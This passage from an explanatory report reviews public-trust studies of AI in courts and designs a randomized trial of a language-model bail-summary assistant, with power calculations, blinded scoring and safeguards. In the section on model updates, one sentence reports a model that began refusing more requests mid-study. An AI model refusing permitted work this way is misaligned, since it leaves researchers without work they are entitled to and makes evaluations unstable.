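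| Perceived judges' trust in AI | White participants' own trust | Black participants' own trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

Black participants trusted AI less than White participants did if they thought judges distrusted it, but more than White participants did if they thought judges trusted it. Fine and colleagues conclude that a judge's endorsement is critical in shaping public trust.

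Their data can't support that conclusion, because nobody assigned these beliefs at random. Each participant answered both survey questions within the same few minutes. Someone who thinks highly of AI may assume that judges do too, in which case hearing a judge express trust in the tool would change nothing. To find out, a researcher would have to tell some participants that the judge trusts the tool and others that the judge doubts it, then compare the groups.

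Participants in the same study could also leave open comments. Some accepted AI as a guide as long as the judge's own reasoning determined the ruling, and others worried that it would learn from wrongly decided cases. The researchers used ChatGPT to find the main themes and checked them by hand. The comments show the kinds of reasons people give, but not how common each one is.

### Polls and studies from other countries

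The American public appears much more supportive of AI in court-system polls. The National Center for State Courts' *State of the State Courts 2024* surveyed 1,000 registered voters in December 2024 and found that 71% wanted their state's courts to use AI to explain legal jargon in plain language, 64% to translate documents, 64% to transcribe hearings and 63% to answer common questions through a chatbot.

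None of these four tasks involves deciding anything, so a person could support all of them and still give a robot judge 1 out of 7. The question also began by mentioning that courts were considering AI "to increase their efficiency", and each task came with an obvious benefit. Voters might have answered differently if the question had mentioned that AI can invent citations instead.

| Source | What the AI does | What people answer | Result |
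| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Center for State Courts | Explains legal terms | Should courts use AI for this? | 71% yes |
| Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia | Decides on bail alone | Was the procedure fair? (1 to 7) | 4.2, against 4.8 for a judge |
| Fine and colleagues | Helps a judge with bail or sentencing | How fair were this judge and judges in general? (1 to 5) | 3.35, against 3.44 without AI |

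These three numbers can't be ranked by how much trust they show. The first has no comparison group, and the other two are meaningful only when compared with the figure for an unassisted judge. That benchmark is modest. In the same poll, 63% of voters had at least some confidence in their state courts, and voters split 47% to 47% on whether the courts provide equal justice to all.

Differences in wording also make it harder to compare countries. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, found that neither human nor automated decisions were consistently seen as fairer. One study it covers found no overall difference across media, health and justice, but people rated automated decisions as fairer for high-impact decisions in health or justice. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found the reverse. Another study in the review found that human oversight made algorithmic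 decisions seem fairer, though still less fair than purely human ones. That result is closer to Fine and colleagues' than to the 2026 hybrid study's.

*Algorithms in the court* likewise describes mixed findings on whether people trust algorithms outside the courts, and says that this trust often depends on the task. It reports that recent studies of judging agree more, finding that people trust human judges more than algorithms, or at least don't trust a fully automated process.

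A Norwegian project could provide a better comparison. Bentsen and Johannesson's *Would People Reject AI Judgments as Being Procedurally Unfair?* describes a vignette experiment on a broad, representative sample of Norwegians. The experiment varies whether AI supports a human judge or decides independently, and whether the system can explain its output. The conference abstract gives the design but no results. Even with results, a difference between Norway and the United States could come from the translation, the story or the legal system. Researchers would need to give people in both countries the same story and scale, and no such study of courts appears to exist.

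Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran their experiments in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, when "an algorithm" probably made people think of a formula. The gap was still there in the 2026 study, but its size in the earlier study may not reflect how people now view a language model that can hold a conversation.

### People with real cases

Almost everyone in these experiments was judging a stranger's case, so they lost nothing when John went to jail. Because John always lost in the 2022 experiments, those experiments also can't show whether people who win their cases object to the use of a machine. Fine and colleagues cite research suggesting that people find algorithmic decisions more legitimate when the outcome is favourable.

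The National Center for State Courts' poll is one of the few sources with separate results for people who have been to court. Between 76% and 80% of those who had received a traffic ticket, been in a lawsuit, represented themselves or been involved in a criminal case wanted AI to explain legal jargon, compared with 71% of all voters. Their experience did not necessarily involve AI, however. They were also keener than other voters on letting trained professionals without a law degree handle simple legal matters, so they may just want courts to be easier to deal with.

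No published study appears to have asked people whether they trust a ruling in their own case after learning that the judge had AI assistance. Such a study would be hard to do in Brazil, for example, because few judges there disclose their use of AI. Every participant in a vignette experiment reads that the judge had AI assistance, so these experiments measure the effect of disclosed assistance. Most real assistance may have no effect on trust until somebody finds out about it.

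The Dane County trial comes closest to measuring trust through people's behavior, because arrested people usually heard about their scores if there was a printout. More of them should have missed court if hearing a score made them feel badly treated and if people who feel that way stop cooperating, but there was no significant difference. This is only indirect evidence, because the printout also changed some bail decisions and nobody asked the defendants how they felt. Appeal rates in Pakistan hardly changed either, but they can't show whether litigants trusted JudgeGPT or even knew about it.

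### Whether trust follows accuracy

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's experiment could not test whether people would rate a decision-maker lower if it made more mistakes, because every version of the vignette described the decision-maker as highly accurate. People who believed it was accurate also thought it was fair, which is sometimes taken as a sign that people trust good systems and distrust bad ones. But this result only links two beliefs, and it doesn't show whether trust depends on a system's actual accuracy.

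The 2026 hybrid study suggests that people can trust rulings equally even when their quality differs. Participants rated thorough and brief reviews alike, although a thorough review should catch more errors. The study did not test this directly, because it varied the judge's effort and not the number of errors.

No experiment on courts appears to have varied a tool's true error rate and measured whether trust changed with it. This would be easier to test for bail than for sentencing, which has no known correct answers, but the existing bail vignettes overstate accuracy, since neither risk scores nor bail judges predict conduct very accurately. If participants read accurate descriptions of both, their ratings of both would probably fall, and the gap in perceived fairness between them could widen or narrow.

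## Choosing a design for a new study

The Pakistan trial did not record who won or who got bail, so a court that wants to know whether a language model changes its rulings will probably have to run its own study. The hypothetical Ridgeway Superior Court, with 150 bail judges in 30 courthouses, plans to buy an assistant. Before each bail hearing, the software would read the police report and court record and write a one-page summary with links to the documents. It would not recommend a decision. Ridgeway's judges demand cash bail in 25% of hearings. The court's managers expect the assistant to lower that to 20%, because judges will notice facts they now miss. Pruitt's file, for example, might show that he was in hospital on the day he missed court.

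### The comparison

Ridgeway has to compare judges who have the assistant with judges who don't, because checking the summaries for errors won't show whether they change rulings.

Ridgeway also has to decide what judges in the control group may use. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had studied how access to language models changes people's performance. Choosing the control condition was one of their main difficulties, because many people's everyday software already includes AI. If Ridgeway bans all AI in the control group, it will measure the effect of using AI compared with using none. If it lets control judges work as usual, including with any chatbot the court already permits, it will measure what the new tool would add to current practice. Since the managers are deciding whether to buy the tool, they should choose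 usual practice.

The assistant also shows links on a tidy screen, which might help judges even without a summary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving the control group the same layout with the AI features switched off. Ridgeway can do this cheaply, and otherwise it might attribute the effect of the layout to the language model.

### Randomising cases

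The cheapest design randomly selects the hearings that get a summary, as Dane County did with its printout. Each judge then serves as her own comparison, so it doesn't matter that some judges are harsher than others. The number of cases needed in each group to detect a fall from 25% to 20% is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5% if the assistant has no effect. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The middle term measures how much yes-or-no decisions vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many cases.

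With about 945 cases in each group, as in the Dane County data, a trial would reliably detect only changes of roughly 5.6 points or more. Smaller effects can still reach statistical significance by chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues report a standard error of 2.0 points for the change in agreement with the recommendation, so any estimate above 3.9 points would be significant. If the true effect were 2 points, a significant estimate in the right direction would be nearly twice that or more.

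Each Ridgeway judge hears about 100 bail cases in four months, so the whole court could supply 2,180 cases in under three weeks. But as in Dane County, judges may apply what they learn from assisted cases to unassisted ones, which would make the trial understate the assistant's effect.

A judge may also react differently to AI assistance when only some of her cases come with it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, by Raji and Liu, models this effect for tools that make recommendations. For example, a judge might follow unwelcome recommendations 20% of the time when almost none of her cases come with one, 40% when half do, and 60% when all do. If following every recommendation would cut cash bail by 20 percentage points, a trial that provided them in half her cases would measure a fall of 8 points, but full adoption would bring a fall of 12.

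A trial can also overstate the effect of full adoption, because a judge with limited patience for high-risk warnings may ignore more of them when every file has one. Raji and Liu simulated such reactions with the Dane County data and found that the measured effect could change a great deal, but they assumed the reactions rather than observing them. They also point out that the Dane County spillover test can't detect a reaction to the overall share of assisted cases, because it only reshuffled their order.

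### Randomising judges or courthouses

If Ridgeway gives some judges the assistant in every case and others in none, the trial resembles full adoption and a judge's own learning no longer blurs the comparison. But 100 decisions by one judge tell researchers less than 100 decisions by different judges, because a harsh judge is harsh all day. The within-judge correlation measures this. A value of 0.05 means that lasting differences between judges account for 5% of the variation in decisions. The required number of cases then grows by a factor of

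1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05 = 5.95

That makes about 6,500 cases, or 65 judges, in each group. Collecting more cases from the same judges helps surprisingly little.

| Cases per judge | Judges needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | 96 |
| 50 | 76 |
| 100 | 65 |
| 200 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 56 |

Ridgeway can reduce the number of judges it needs by far more if it uses each judge's past record. If judges' cash-bail rates last year predict 80% of the lasting differences between them, researchers can adjust for those rates, and about 22 judges in each group are enough. The court can check the 80% figure against its own files before the study starts.

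Judges who work in the same building may still share the assistant. In Pakistan, Mehmood and colleagues gave each judge a password-protected account, said that anyone who shared it would lose access, and checked the logs for suspicious changes of internet address. They also tested whether control judges in districts with heavier use gave different survey answers, and found no clear sign that they did. The test covered attitudes and reported AI use, so it doesn't show whether a colleague's assistant influenced anyone's rulings.

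Randomising whole courthouses would prevent most sharing. It would also keep lawyers from picking up habits in front of assisted judges and using them before unassisted judges in the same courthouse. Ridgeway has too few courthouses for this design. With 500 cases in each courthouse and a within-courthouse correlation of 0.03, the sample-size multiplier is 15.97, so the trial would need 35 courthouses in each group.

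Ridgeway should therefore randomly assign judges within each courthouse to work with or without the assistant, so that local policing and jail crowding affect both groups alike. Cases must keep going to judges by rota, because the groups would no longer hear similar cases if a clerk started sending the thickest files to judges with the assistant.

If the past records prove as useful as hoped, the court can use three groups of 50 judges. The first group would get the assistant's summary in all of their cases, the second in half and the third in none. Comparing the second group's hearings without the summary to the third group's hearings would show how much judges learn from the assistant.

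### Outcomes and blinded scoring

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises naming one primary outcome before the trial. For Ridgeway, this is the share of hearings that end in cash bail, which shows whether decisions changed. To judge whether decisions improved, the court needs other outcomes, most obviously missed court dates and new arrests. Researchers should also check a random sample of summaries against the files and count how often judges repeat a summary's mistakes in their reasons. This measures over-reliance without planting errors in real cases.

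Experts need to read the rulings to judge their legal quality. They can use a fixed list to check some points, such as whether the judge gave a reason the law allows, counted the missed dates correctly and considered release without payment. The Los Angeles study of default judgments by Worledge and colleagues used such a list. The other points are matters of opinion, so the experts should score them without knowing which judges had the assistant. To hide this, an administrator removes names, dates and links from the rulings and shuffles them, then gives them to experts who have no other role in the study.

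Experts often disagree. The two lawyers in the Pakistan trial agreed 73% of the time, and guessing would produce 50% agreement, so their reliability was about (73 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.46. *Principles and Guidelines* gives 0.70 as an example of a minimum reliability. Averaging the scores of three readers with the lawyers' reliability would raise it to about 3 × 0.46 / (1 + 2 × 0.46), or 0.72.

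Averaging doesn't help if all three readers prefer fluent AI prose. Ridgeway should ask them afterwards to guess which rulings came from assisted judges. If they guess well, the blinding has partly failed, and the items on the fixed list should count for more than the readers' general impressions.

Expert scoring takes a lot of time. To detect a fall in the share of faulty rulings from 10% to 5%, experts would have to read about 430 rulings from each of two groups, before allowing for clustering. If three experts each spent 15 minutes on every ruling, that would take roughly 650 hours. The court should draw the sample at random from all rulings instead of letting judges choose the rulings, as judges in Pakistan did.

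### Model updates and fading use

Unlike a drug, a language model can change during a trial if the company updates it. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests while the researcher's team was still designing its experiment. If all users get an update at once, the comparison between groups remains fair, but the result covers more than one version of the model. If some judges get the update before others, it can bias comparisons between them. In Pakistan, according to the cost records, JudgeGPT began using the GPT-4 family in August 2024, five months after the first judges got access, so judges who joined after that never used the original model.

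Ridgeway should ask the vendor to guarantee one version for the whole trial and to record the version with every summary. It can also run the same 50 old files through the assistant each week to catch unannounced changes. If an update is unavoidable, everyone should get it on the same day, and the researchers should report results from before and after.

A frozen model will be out of date when the results appear. Repeating the trial with each new model would be expensive, but the court can have the new model summarise the files used in the trial, then check the summaries for omissions and errors. If the new summaries are at least as accurate as the old ones and look much the same, judges will probably use them in similar ways.

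Judges in Virginia and Pakistan used their tools less as time passed, so researchers could mistake a novelty effect for a lasting one if a trial ran for only four months. The Ridgeway trial should run for at least a year, and researchers should report the effect separately for each four-month block, alongside the share of judges still opening the summaries. The control group has to wait until the trial ends to get the summaries. Researchers should then follow defendants until their cases end, since some court dates will fall after the last hearing in the trial.

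### The analysis plan

Some judges will never open the assistant. The main analysis should still measure the intention-to-treat effect, because comparing users with non-users would mix the assistant's effect with the effects of whatever makes some judges keen to use it.

An effect is much harder to detect when some judges don't use the assistant. If it lowers the rate of cash bail by 5 percentage points among judges who use it, but only 60% do, the average fall is 3 points. Detecting that takes about 3,130 cases in each group instead of 1,090, before allowing for clustering. With the adjustment for past records and a year of hearings (300 per judge), about 42 judges in each group would be enough, so groups of 50 are still large enough.

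Researchers can estimate the effect on users by dividing the average effect by the difference in usage rates between the groups, which here gives 3 / 0.6 = 5 points. This assumes that access changes nothing for judges who never open the assistant. In Pakistan, Mehmood and colleagues made a similar adjustment, which raised the estimated effect of JudgeGPT and its course from 212 extra prompts per judge to about 270.

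Before the first hearing, Ridgeway should publish the primary outcome, the rules for excluding cases, the method of analysis and the subgroups it will examine. Testing whether the assistant affects black and white defendants differently takes about four times as many cases as testing its overall effect, so a court that wants to know has to plan for that many cases or acknowledge that its study won't answer the question.

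*Principles and Guidelines* also recommends a false-alarm rate of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about AI, because early studies influence later ones and researchers have many ways to analyse their data. That would raise the basic requirement from 1,090 to about 1,850 cases in each group. A 5% rate seems reasonable for a purchase that Ridgeway can cancel, but a researcher who wants to claim that language models change judges' rulings in general should meet the 0.5% threshold.

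### Withholding or supplying the assistant

Random assignment is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the tool helps, because the court can't say which group is worse off. If Ridgeway could afford only 75 licences in the first year anyway, a lottery would also be a fairer way to hand them out than seniority.

Defendants have the most at stake, but they have not agreed to take part. In the Pakistan study, the judges gave informed consent and two ethics boards approved the research. Mehmood and colleagues identified worse or more biased decisions as a primary risk to litigants, and responded by measuring the quality of opinions and other outcomes. Researchers can detect harm this way, but only after someone has lost a case because of it.

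Before the trial starts, Ridgeway can test the assistant on closed files and cancel the trial if the summaries invent convictions. During the trial, an independent group should review errors every month and be able to stop the trial under rules set beforehand. Lawyers on both sides should get the summary before the hearing, so that Pruitt's lawyer can point out that the "prior assault" is from another Pruitt's record.

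Being open with defendants makes one analysis harder, because the Dane County method of comparing error rates relies on single-blinding. Measuring the main result, the share of hearings ending in cash bail, doesn't require blinding, so Ridgeway has little reason to withhold information from defendants.

Withholding the tool becomes harder to justify as evidence builds up. If the monthly reviews show that unassisted judges keep jailing people because of misread records, the court should correct those cases immediately, even though this shrinks the measured effect. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests offering the tool to the control group afterwards. For a court, that makes sense only if the tool helped, because defendants bear the risk of a tool that is convenient for judges. The usage logs also need protection. Mehmood and colleagues list punitive monitoring as a foreseeable misuse of performance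 data, and a judge who fears it may click on every summary without reading any.

### A checklist for published claims

*Principles and Guidelines* suggests restating a finding in one sentence that names the people, the tool, the outcome, the size of the effect with its margin of error, the comparison and the period. For Ridgeway, it might read: "Among bail judges in Ridgeway, access to the assistant lowered the share of hearings ending in cash bail by 3 points (margin 2), compared with the same screen without summaries, over 12 months." These questions help to fill in the sentence for someone else's study:

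1. Did the study compare judges with and without the tool, or only test the tool by itself?
2. What did the judges without it have instead?
3. What did the researchers randomise, and how many of those units were there? Ten thousand cases are a small sample if the tool went to two judges and not to two others.
4. Did the researchers name this outcome before they saw the data?
5. Is the effect in percentage points or per cent? Worledge and colleagues' "6.0% more accurate" and their gain of 5.3 points are the same result.
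6. If the study found no effect, how large an effect could it have missed?
7. Does the main result include people who had the tool but ignored it?
8. If the claim is that rulings improved, who decided what counts as better, and did they know which rulings had AI assistance?
9. Which version of the model did the judges use, and were they still using it at the end?
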